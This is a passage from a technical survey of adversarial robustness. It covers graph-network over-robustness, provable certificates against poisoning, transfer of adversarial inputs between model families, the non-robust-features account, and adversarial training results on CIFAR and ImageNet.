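| $K$ | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and links | 1 false link | 3 false links | Number of links plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
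| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

The last column uses Nettack's budget. When the node features give little information about the labels, edits within this budget change the best prediction for almost every node, so a network that never changed its prediction would fail to use good evidence.

Gosch and colleagues therefore call an edit adversarial only if it changes the network's correct answer while the best answer stays the same. If the best answer changes and the network keeps its old one, they call the network over-robust. They tested a graph convolutional network at $K = 0.5$ by adding false links between a node and nodes of the other class with similar features, with a budget equal to the node's number of links. In this test, 30.3% of the network's measured robustness was over-robustness, compared with 11.4% under Nettack.

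The same network can be both too rigid and too easy to fool. It has to infer a neighbour's class from its features, so a link to a very typical member of the other class may affect its prediction too much, and a link to an untypical member too little. The best classifier gives both links the same weight because it uses the neighbours' actual classes. Adding label propagation, which passes the known labels along the links, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

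Nobody knows the best classifier for a real citation graph. On Cora-ML, the typical paper with only one link kept its predicted subject until it had gained more than 10 false links to papers on another subject. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the predictions that withstood the most false links are over-robust, meaning that they stay the same even after the true label has changed.

Whether this is a fault depends on what counts as the true label. A paper on neural networks doesn't become a paper on genetics because someone adds false citations, just as a malicious PDF file stays malicious however its keyword counts change. Even in the synthetic graphs, the edits change which class best fits the evidence, but not the node's original class. If the original class is the true label, Nettack's false citations never change it, though enough of them can mislead even the best classifier.

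Rigidity is easier to call a fault when the change in links is genuine. If a fraudster takes over an honest person's account, the account's true label changes, but a rigid network may keep classifying it as honest because its features still look honest.

The problem affects the absolute figures more than comparisons between networks. Under strong attacks, Gosch and colleagues' measure ranked the networks in the same order as the ordinary measure, but under weak attacks the order could change considerably.

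### Rewriting a graph network as a support vector machine

Proving that a network withstands poisoning is hard because every change to the training data produces a different network. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024) avoids this problem by treating extremely wide networks as support vector machines. When trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on the last layer's weights, such a network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine whose kernel is the network's neural tangent kernel. For a graph network, this kernel compares nodes after message passing, so it takes the graph's links into account.

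A support vector machine's training problem is convex, and simple conditions identify its solution. Each labelled node must be in one of three states:

- It lies on the correct side, outside the margin, and has a weight $\alpha_i$ of zero.
- It lies exactly on the edge of the margin, and its weight can be anywhere from zero to the limit $C$.
- It intrudes into the margin and has the full weight $C$.

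Instead of training the model, a solver can therefore search over the possible states of the labelled nodes and the attacker's changes together. If the lowest score it finds for a test node still has the original sign, no permitted change to the training data can alter that prediction. The search slows down quickly as the number of labelled nodes grows, so it suits graphs with few labelled nodes.

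This certificate covers changes to the nodes' features. Such changes alter the kernel, and the method allows each kernel entry to vary separately within its own range, so it can underestimate robustness. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) covers an attacker who mislabels some training nodes. The labels don't enter the kernel, so this second certificate is exact for infinitely wide networks. Neither certificate covers false links.

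Links help graph networks resist attacks when the attacker can't change them. In the exact study, networks separated the two largest classes of Cora-ML using 20 labelled papers. With one wrong label, 79.1% of the other papers were still both correctly classified and provably safe for APPNP, a network that repeatedly spreads its predictions along the links. The figure was 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for a fully connected network, which ignores links. Graph networks also did better than the fully connected one when the attacker could change the features of every labelled node.

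These percentages are for an attacker who can choose a different wrong label for each paper under test. More predictions survive if the attacker must use the same wrong labels against all the papers at once. For a graph convolutional network, 86.4% of predictions were safe from one wrong label, 55.6% from two and 46.8% from three. The share then levelled off and did not fall between four and five wrong labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other graphs and don't know the cause.

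No design was the most robust on every graph. Removing the ReLU from a graph convolutional network improved its ranking on all of them, but adding layers with shortcuts between them didn't help. In the study of changed features, GraphSAGE and GIN, both in versions that sum over neighbours, had the lowest certified accuracy among graph networks. Their low scores may partly reflect the certificate, which is tighter for some designs than for others. In the exact study, GraphSAGE and GIN withstood one wrong label on Citeseer better than the graph convolutional network did.

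On synthetic graphs, more links made a graph convolutional network safer from small changes to features or labels but more vulnerable to large ones.

For networks of finite width, the guarantees hold only with high probability and only if the network is wide enough. The bound on the difference between the network's scores and the support vector machine's shrinks like $\ln w/\sqrt w$, where $w$ is the width of the narrowest layer. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 units per layer therefore reduces the bound only by a factor of about six.

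## One attack tried on several kinds of model

Biggio and colleagues altered PDF files to evade a substitute detector, and the files also evaded the real one. Nettack's edits were designed for a simplified graph network but also fooled full graph networks. Adversarial inputs can also transfer between models with very different designs, so part of the cause may lie in what those models have in common. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adversarial inputs can transfer between tasks too, for example from a model that labels every part of a picture to one that detects objects.

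### Transfer between model families

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five kinds of model on MNIST: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. They made adversarial inputs against each model and counted how many the other models got wrong. They attacked the convolutional network and logistic regression with a single sign step of 0.25 per pixel.

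| Model tested | Inputs made against | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | Logistic regression | 91.43% |
| Decision tree | Logistic regression | 87.42% |
| Majority vote of all five models | Logistic regression | 44.14% |
| Decision tree | Each of the five in turn | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Convolutional network | Each of the five in turn | 0.82% to 38.27% |

The high rate for the support vector machine is unsurprising, because logistic regression is also linear and was trained on the same images. The convolutional network's rates are much lower, even though they include the rate for inputs made against the network itself. A single-step attack fooled it less than half the time even with full knowledge of its weights, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would fare against a stronger attack. The lowest rates may also be due to the inputs made against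 the decision tree, because their perturbations were only about a tenth as large as the others.

Papernot and colleagues also split the training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each set. Adversarial inputs transferred between logistic regression models at rates above 94%, and between convolutional networks at rates of at least 49%. Support vector machines were somewhat more resistant to inputs made against one another, and Papernot and colleagues suggest their wide margins could be the reason. But the attack on them used a size setting of 1.5, compared with 5 in the test across model families, so smaller perturbations may explain the resistance.

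An attacker can exploit transfer with very little information. Papernot and colleagues trained a logistic regression substitute using 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon. They then used the substitute to make adversarial inputs, and Amazon's classifier got 96.19% of them wrong. For a classifier hosted by Google, the figure was 88.94%.

### Good substitutes and easy targets

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used the first-order estimate to work out what transfer depends on. Suppose the attacker moves an input by an $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon$ along the substitute's loss gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

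$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla \ell_{\text{target}}\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. With full knowledge of the target, the attacker could make the cosine 1. If it is 0.25, the transferred attack needs a perturbation about four times as long for the same effect. Two random directions in a space of 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, which would make the attack 28 times as long. Even a modest agreement between gradients therefore makes transfer much easier.

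To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained models to tell 8s from 9s, using one set of 5,900 digits for the targets and another for the substitutes. The models included linear and Gaussian-kernel support vector machines and fully connected networks, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. Regularisation is a penalty, usually on large weights, that keeps a model from following its training data too closely.

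The strongly regularised versions were harder to fool directly, but on average they made better substitutes for crafting attacks on other models, given the same limit on perturbation size. Their scores vary more smoothly and change less when the training data change, so a perturbation that fools one of them is more likely to fool another model. The attacks were about as successful when the substitutes were trained on only a fifth of the data. Models whose gradients were closer in direction were fooled by more similar perturbations.

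Gradient length predicted which models were easy to fool, but only among those trained by the same method. Weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool. A model is easy to fool when its gradient is large relative to its score, as the earlier formula for robust distance shows, and different training methods produce scores on different scales.

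Demontis and colleagues also tested poisoning and found that the best substitutes were usually regularised about as strongly as the target. Poisoned data designed for a substitute sometimes did more damage than data designed for the target itself. They explain that an attack on a smoother model may not get stuck where an attack on the target would. Transfer can therefore expose a false impression of robustness, like the one given by gradient attacks that stalled on narrow Gaussian kernels.

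### Directions that fool several models

If a perturbation doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly, many different ones can work on the same image. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of length 5 fooled a network on MNIST. Under the first-order estimate, a perturbation of a given length succeeds only if its cosine with the gradient is at least some value $\alpha$. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them can succeed. If the boundary is at a distance of 1 along the gradient, a perturbation of length 5 needs a cosine of at least 0.2, so at most 25 perpendicular directions can succeed.

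Perturbations made against one network were tried on a second network of the same general type but with a different number of layers or different filters.

| Networks | Directions that fooled the first | Directions that also fooled the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

Random mixtures of the successful directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89%. This adds to Goodfellow and colleagues' evidence that adversarial inputs fill continuous regions rather than scattered pockets. The figure of about 25 shared directions depends on the perturbation length allowed. By the formula, doubling that length would quadruple the number of directions, but a length of 5 is already about three times the average perturbation that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool digit networks.

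*PubDef* (2023) looked for shared directions by checking whether different attacks on the same image resemble each other. It compared 264 adversarial versions of each of three CIFAR-10 images, made by attacking various public models. It found some evidence that a few directions accounted for most of the variation, but only among attacks on models whose training included attacked images.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two models' boundaries are. In the direction that fooled a fully connected digit network, its boundary was 1.64 away from the input on average, and the boundary of another such network was only 0.32 nearer or farther. An attacker who goes slightly beyond the first boundary will therefore often cross the second. The boundaries of different kinds of model were also close in harmless directions, such as the line from one digit to a real digit of another class.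 Models trained for the same task seem to divide the input space in similar ways, at least near the data. The gaps between boundaries were much larger for attacks designed for a support vector machine, perhaps because this machine learned to separate each digit from all the others.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, can fool an image network on many photographs. Tramèr and colleagues built one for the 3s and 7s of MNIST without using a model. They subtracted the average image of one class from that of the other, scaled the difference to length 4, and used it to shift every digit towards the opposite class. Some of the altered digits contained a faint trace of another digit, but their correct labels were still obvious.

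| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The same method reduced the accuracy of a linear malware detector to 65% and that of a neural network to 72% by changing, on average, fewer than 10 of an app's 1,000 features. So an attacker can find a harmful direction from the data alone, as Vardi and colleagues' theorem predicts for networks trained on nearly perpendicular inputs. The attack was least effective on the convolutional network, which fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that its early layers preserve the direction between the class averages less well than those of the fully connected network.

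Adversarial inputs transfer between two models when both rely on the same fragile evidence, but accurate models that are easy to fool don't have to share that evidence. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear and a quadratic model that told 3s from 7s. Adversarial images originally transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels at the centre of every image, giving them the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and separate the digits perfectly. Both models were still easy to fool, but the usual perturbations fooled only the linear model, and altering the signs at the centre fooled only the quadratic one.

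### Predictive features that people do not notice

In real photographs, what would that fragile evidence be? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that it consists of patterns that really do help to predict the class, even though people don't notice them. They call any number $g(x)$ computed from the input a feature, shifted so that its average is zero. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, the feature is useful if $y\,g(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has done as much harm as the budget allows:

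$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Bigr] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The keyword /Linearized in PDF files is an example that people can understand. It does indicate a legitimate file, but anyone can add it.

A small calculation shows why training would favour such features. In this example, one feature averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second, independent feature averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both are normally distributed, the first alone classifies 84% of inputs correctly and the second alone 97.7%. The most accurate classifier uses both, with weights of 1 and 40, and is right 98.7% of the time. A typical input is then only 0.125 from the boundary, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the first feature. The second feature's weak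 signal carries over to new data, unlike the accidental differences that tilted Tanay and Griffin's hard-margin machine.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on images by training a network on labels that look wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class at random and changed the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
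3. They labelled the changed image with the target class. A picture that people would still call a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

The second network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing useful.

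A stricter version chose the target class by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, was labelled "cat". The visible features then consistently matched the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would classify ordinary dogs as cats. Accuracy fell but was still far above chance.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
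| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it activated the last hidden layer of an attack-resistant network in the same way as the training image. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with considerable robustness. When they repeated the experiment using an ordinary network to adjust the images, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

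Ilyas and colleagues think this also explains transfer, because networks trained on similar data tend to find the same useful patterns. They trained five network designs on the rule-based images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial inputs most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Five designs is a small sample, but the result fits their explanation.

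### Objections to the feature account

The random-target experiment may be flawed because the attack could also slightly change the visible features, and the second network could learn from those changes. In a reply to the study, Gabriel Goh estimated this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the test accuracy. Leakage can't explain the rule-based result, because there the visible features lead to the wrong answer.

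Preetum Nakkiran raised a more fundamental objection by constructing adversarial inputs that fool one network but don't transfer to others. When he trained a new network on them with their target labels, it did not learn to classify ordinary images. These inputs don't exploit predictive features, so they are closer to the "bugs" in the title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds of adversarial input exist, and the result supports their account of transfer, since the inputs that didn't transfer also didn't teach a new network to classify ordinary images. But it means a network could stop using every non-robust feature and still have adversarial inputs.

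*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. Like Ilyas and colleagues, the study extracted robust and non-robust features from networks trained on labels, but it then gave them to models that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. The non-robust features helped these models much less than ordinary or robust features did. This suggests that non-robust features are shortcuts suited to training with labels, although most of the classifiers under attack are trained that way. The study also found that networks trained normally on the supposedly robust images mostly failed under AutoAttack, which weakens the companion experiment.

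The relabelling experiments show that many adversarial perturbations contain information about the classes. They don't identify the patterns in those perturbations or account for the network's design. With Singla and colleagues' dot images, for example, the design determined whether a network relied on average brightness, a fragile feature.

### How much of the image space a class fills

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they start with images of random noise and change each one by following the gradient until the network is that confident that it shows, say, a cat.

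They measure the dimension of a set of images in two ways. The participation ratio is

$$d = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j \lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the images along perpendicular directions chosen so that the values are uncorrelated. If 100 directions have equal variance, the ratio is 100. If one of them has a variance of 100 and the other 99 have a variance of 1, it is only 3.9. The second measure estimates dimension from each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the true dimension is high.

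The table compares CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values each, with the class regions of a convolutional network. The network classified 94.78% of ordinary images correctly, but none correctly under attack.

| Measure | Photographs of one class | Region the network assigns to the class |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Nearest neighbours | about 20 | at least 500 |

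Salvatore and colleagues' summary figure compares 3,060 with 20, but these numbers come from different measures. The gap is very large by either measure, and it was also very large for CLIP, which learns from images and captions. In CLIP, a string of random letters had a region of about the same dimension as a meaningful description.

They use this to give a geometric explanation: a region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more accurate under AutoAttack, and images lay farther from their regions. Even the most robust networks had regions of far higher dimension than the photographs.

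This correlation is not enough to show that high dimension causes adversarial inputs, because the sampling method alone could produce it. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is about 3,072. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change turns noise into a confident "cat", and the sampled images keep nearly all the variation of the noise. Fooling a more robust network requires larger changes, which may remove much of that variation, so the low dimension could be a result of robustness.

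Using photographs for the comparison also makes a large gap more likely. People would still recognise a cat if faint noise altered any of the 3,072 values, so the set of images that people would call a cat extends in every direction too. Photographs are only a small sample of that set, and they vary mostly in broad patterns of light and dark.

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a model in which the class region is an ellipsoid at a random position. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. That still leaves a distance of about 7, while the perturbations in their attacks, limited to 8/255 per pixel, have a length of at most 1.74. The ellipsoid model therefore shows that a higher dimension can bring a region closer, but it doesn't explain why the perturbations that fool real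 networks are so small.

A direct test would be to reduce the dimension of a network's class regions without training on attacked images, then measure its robustness. The strong correlation between spatial frequencies and robustness, described earlier, failed a similar test. High dimension alone also doesn't explain why attacks transfer between networks, since two networks could each have a region close to every image but in different directions.

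### Side-by-side measurements

These accounts don't show which kind of model is hardest to fool, and direct comparisons haven't settled the question. Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues (*Testing the limits*, 2025) compared a fully connected network with four convolutional ones: two small networks (LeNet and one other), MobileNetV2, which is designed for phones, and the larger VGG11. They attacked the networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a very small perturbation. Vulnerability varied with the network and the attack, and the simpler networks sometimes did better than the more complex ones.

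Zarras and colleagues conclude that an attack and its settings have to suit the network. This makes it hard to compare designs, because a network can look robust only because the attack didn't suit it. The four attacks also need different measures of success. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent keep the perturbation within a fixed size, so the natural measure is the accuracy that remains. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack normally have no such limit and should eventually fool almost any network, so the informative measure is how large the perturbation had to be.

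Rankings can also reverse as the budget grows. Suppose network A has a robust distance of 0.5 for half of the images and 3 for the rest, while network B has a distance of 1.5 for all of them. A budget of 1 leaves A with 50% accuracy and B with 100%, but a budget of 2 leaves A with 50% and B with 0%. The choice of norm also matters. Demontis and colleagues easily fooled groups of decision trees by slightly changing all the pixels of a digit, because some of the trees' tests depended on tiny differences. One test checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The same kind of model was much harder to fool in malware detection, where the attacker could change only a few features.

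Comparisons between models also depend on their accuracy on ordinary inputs. If one network classifies 95 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 60 after it, and another goes from 80 to 56, the first is more accurate under attack. But it has lost 37% of its correct answers and the second only 30%, so ranking them by the attack's success rate would make the second look more robust.

None of the studies by Papernot, Tramèr, Demontis, Zarras and their respective colleagues included a graph network, and it's hard to see how to compare one with the other models on equal terms. A support vector machine or a fully connected network could classify the papers in Cora by their words alone, and an attacker could change the same number of words for each model. False citations wouldn't affect the models that ignore links, but those models would also lack the evidence from genuine citations. Sabanayagam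 and colleagues' test with wrong training labels came closest to equal terms, but the attacker couldn't change the links.

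## Training each kind of model against attacks

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training inputs but doesn't account for nearby inputs. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging perturbation of each training input and lowers the loss on the perturbed input instead. It is a defence, but it also provides evidence about why networks can be fooled. If changing only the training makes a network much harder to fool, its design can't be the whole reason it was easy to fool before.

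### The worst loss within the budget

Adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ for the loss and $N$ for the number of examples. The inner step finds a damaging perturbation for each input while the weights stay fixed. The outer step changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Training alternates between the two, because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

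For a network, the inner step is only approximate. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and, after each one, moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

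### Linear models

For a linear score, the inner step has an exact answer. The worst perturbation lowers $y f(x)$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, so the worst logistic loss is

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(y f(x)\,-\,\epsilon\|w\|_*)}\bigr).$$

Training against attacks changes the hinge loss of a linear support vector machine to $\max(0,\ 1-y f(x)+\epsilon\|w\|_*)$. Each input can be perturbed by up to $\epsilon$, whereas in Xu and colleagues' theorem on ordinary regularisation, all the inputs share one limit on their total perturbation.

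Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training with an ordinary penalty on this sum. The penalty adds to the loss however well the model does, whereas adversarial training puts the sum inside the loss, so the sum's influence fades once the model classifies the perturbed input confidently. When the worst-case score is 5, for example, the slope of the loss is less than 1% of its maximum. But if a model already underfits its data, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

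Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, show that if a linear classifier can separate the data even after the worst perturbations, adversarial training by gradient descent with any fixed step size approaches the linear classifier with the widest $\ell_2$ margin on the perturbed data. Ordinary training approaches the one with the widest margin on the original data.

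One of their examples has two inputs from the positive class, $(0.5,\ 0.25)$ and $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, and a boundary that must pass through the origin. The attacker can change each value by up to 0.25, which is enough to reduce the second value of the first input to zero, so a classifier trained against this attack ignores the second value. The table gives the distance from the boundary to the nearest input, calculated with the formula for linear classifiers.

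| Training | Direction of the weights | $\ell_\infty$ distance | $\ell_1$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (2, 1) | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial ($\ell_\infty$) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks moved the decision boundary farther from the inputs in that norm but closer in the $\ell_1$ norm. This training favours a few large weights over many small ones, which helps an attacker who can make one large change.

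The weights approach their final direction very slowly. In this example the remaining error after $t$ steps shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, a ratio that is still about 0.2 after a million steps. Feng and Paudice also proved that no single guarantee on the loss covers all datasets. For any number of steps $T$ above a minimum, they constructed a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed level after $T$ steps, whatever the step size. It contains one input with a single large value and a huge number of values smaller than the budget. The weights on the small values should be zero, but gradient descent keeps overshooting, and the errors add up. For $T=100$ the input needs 1.6 billion small values, so we can infer little from this about ordinary data.

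Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model's score can't stay constant around each training point and still differ between points, because its slope is the same everywhere. Even perfect training can't change this. A neural network's score can be flat around each point and change quickly in between. For the 2,500 perpendicular inputs discussed earlier, no linear classifier can keep every input more than a distance of 2 from its boundary, while the ReLU network with one neuron per input keeps each of them at a distance of 50.

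### Early results on handwritten digits

Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to make adversarial training fast enough to be practical. They trained a fully connected maxout network on equal parts of ordinary digits and digits changed by a single sign step of 0.25 per pixel. Its error on digits attacked in the same way was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained only on ordinary digits. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the improvement came from training on changes in the harmful directions.

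In a network with 1,600 units per layer, test error on ordinary digits was 1.14% after ordinary training and averaged 0.78% after adversarial training. However, when the adversarially trained network was fooled by an attack, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

This test used the same attack as the training, which can make a model look more robust than it is. Networks trained against single-step attacks sometimes learn to resist only those and suddenly lose their robustness to attacks with more steps, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its own fast training method failed this way in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. After the researchers added a safeguard, none of four runs failed, and a ResNet18 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.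 Only multi-step training did better in their comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

### The best results on photographs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in each category and the highest accuracy any ordinary network reached on unchanged images.

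| Images and budget | Accuracy under attack | Same network, unchanged images | Best ordinary network, unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The leading CIFAR networks are convolutional, and the leading ImageNet network is a transformer. A convolutional network similar to the CIFAR ones but with ordinary training gets 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 8/255, so much of its weakness comes from its training rather than from convolution.

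The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary networks also differ in design from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared networks of the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unchanged images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The leaderboard may also be out of date, since its newest entry is from 2024. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% on ImageNet at 4/255 with a transformer of a billion weights, trained on about a billion images from the web. To reduce the computation needed, they trained mostly on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on larger images with three-step attacks.

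All four networks in the table use *MeanSparse* (2024), a modification made after adversarial training. It replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with the average itself, which blocks small variations. This also creates flat stretches that could stall a gradient attack, so the researchers designed an attack that accounts for the modification. They tested it on a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than the networks in the table. The new attack was more effective than the standard one, but the modified network was still significantly more robust than the unmodified one.

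### Data, design and size

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, gives an idea of how much a model's design matters. After 2,000 passes of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a transformer reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with an earlier 70.69% for a convolutional network with three times as many weights. A larger transformer reached 74.97% after 10,000 passes, with 95.76% accuracy on unchanged images.

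Additional training images made a much bigger difference. Trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, the smaller transformer kept 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step attack. When 90% of its training images came from an image generator, it kept 73.8%, and its accuracy on unchanged images rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. A network can learn to resist attacks on its training images without resisting attacks on new ones, and training on more varied images reduces this gap.

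Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that adversarially trained networks became more robust when a few convolutional layers replaced the step that cuts an image into patches. But in Shao and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, adding convolutional layers to an ordinarily trained transformer made it more vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations. The effect of convolutional layers therefore seems to depend on the training objective.

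Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far larger networks and more data could take adversarial training. They trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for perfect generated images, becomes

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Increasing $N$ and $D$ shrinks the first two terms but leaves $E$ unchanged. The researchers used the formula to help choose better sizes. One of their networks, with 79 million weights, beat an earlier record holder with 267 million, and their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

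The same formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. This estimate is extrapolated over many orders of magnitude from one family of networks, so better designs or training methods could change it a great deal.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate of attacks by about 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 3.2%. Its attacks included covering parts of an image and changing the image's style, but did not search for the worst perturbation within a norm bound, so its results aren't directly comparable to those from attacks that do.

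### When the attacked image really does look different

The predicted limit of 90% may be due more to the test than to the networks. Under AutoAttack, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 images, including those it already got wrong without an attack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions, and the study judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, most of the human participants made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

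Those 727 images don't meet the definition of an adversarial input used here, because the correct label has changed or become unclear. The study is small and its participants were not independent, but it shows that 8/255 per pixel is no longer a safe limit for very robust networks. An attacker can fool an ordinary network by exploiting patterns that people don't notice. Once training has made the network ignore most of those patterns, the attacker has to alter what people can see.

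Salvatore and colleagues found further evidence of this change in images they made from random noise. The images still looked like noise when made with an ordinary network, but a network that kept 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for a few classes. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' proposal that ordinary training rewards predictive but fragile features and that adversarial training discourages them.

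### Attacks in a norm that training did not cover

A network that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few. On a 224-by-224 colour image, an $\ell_1$ budget of 75 lets an attacker change 75 of the 150,528 values from zero to the maximum. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 limits the change in each value to 4/255 of the maximum, so training with that budget does not include such attacks.

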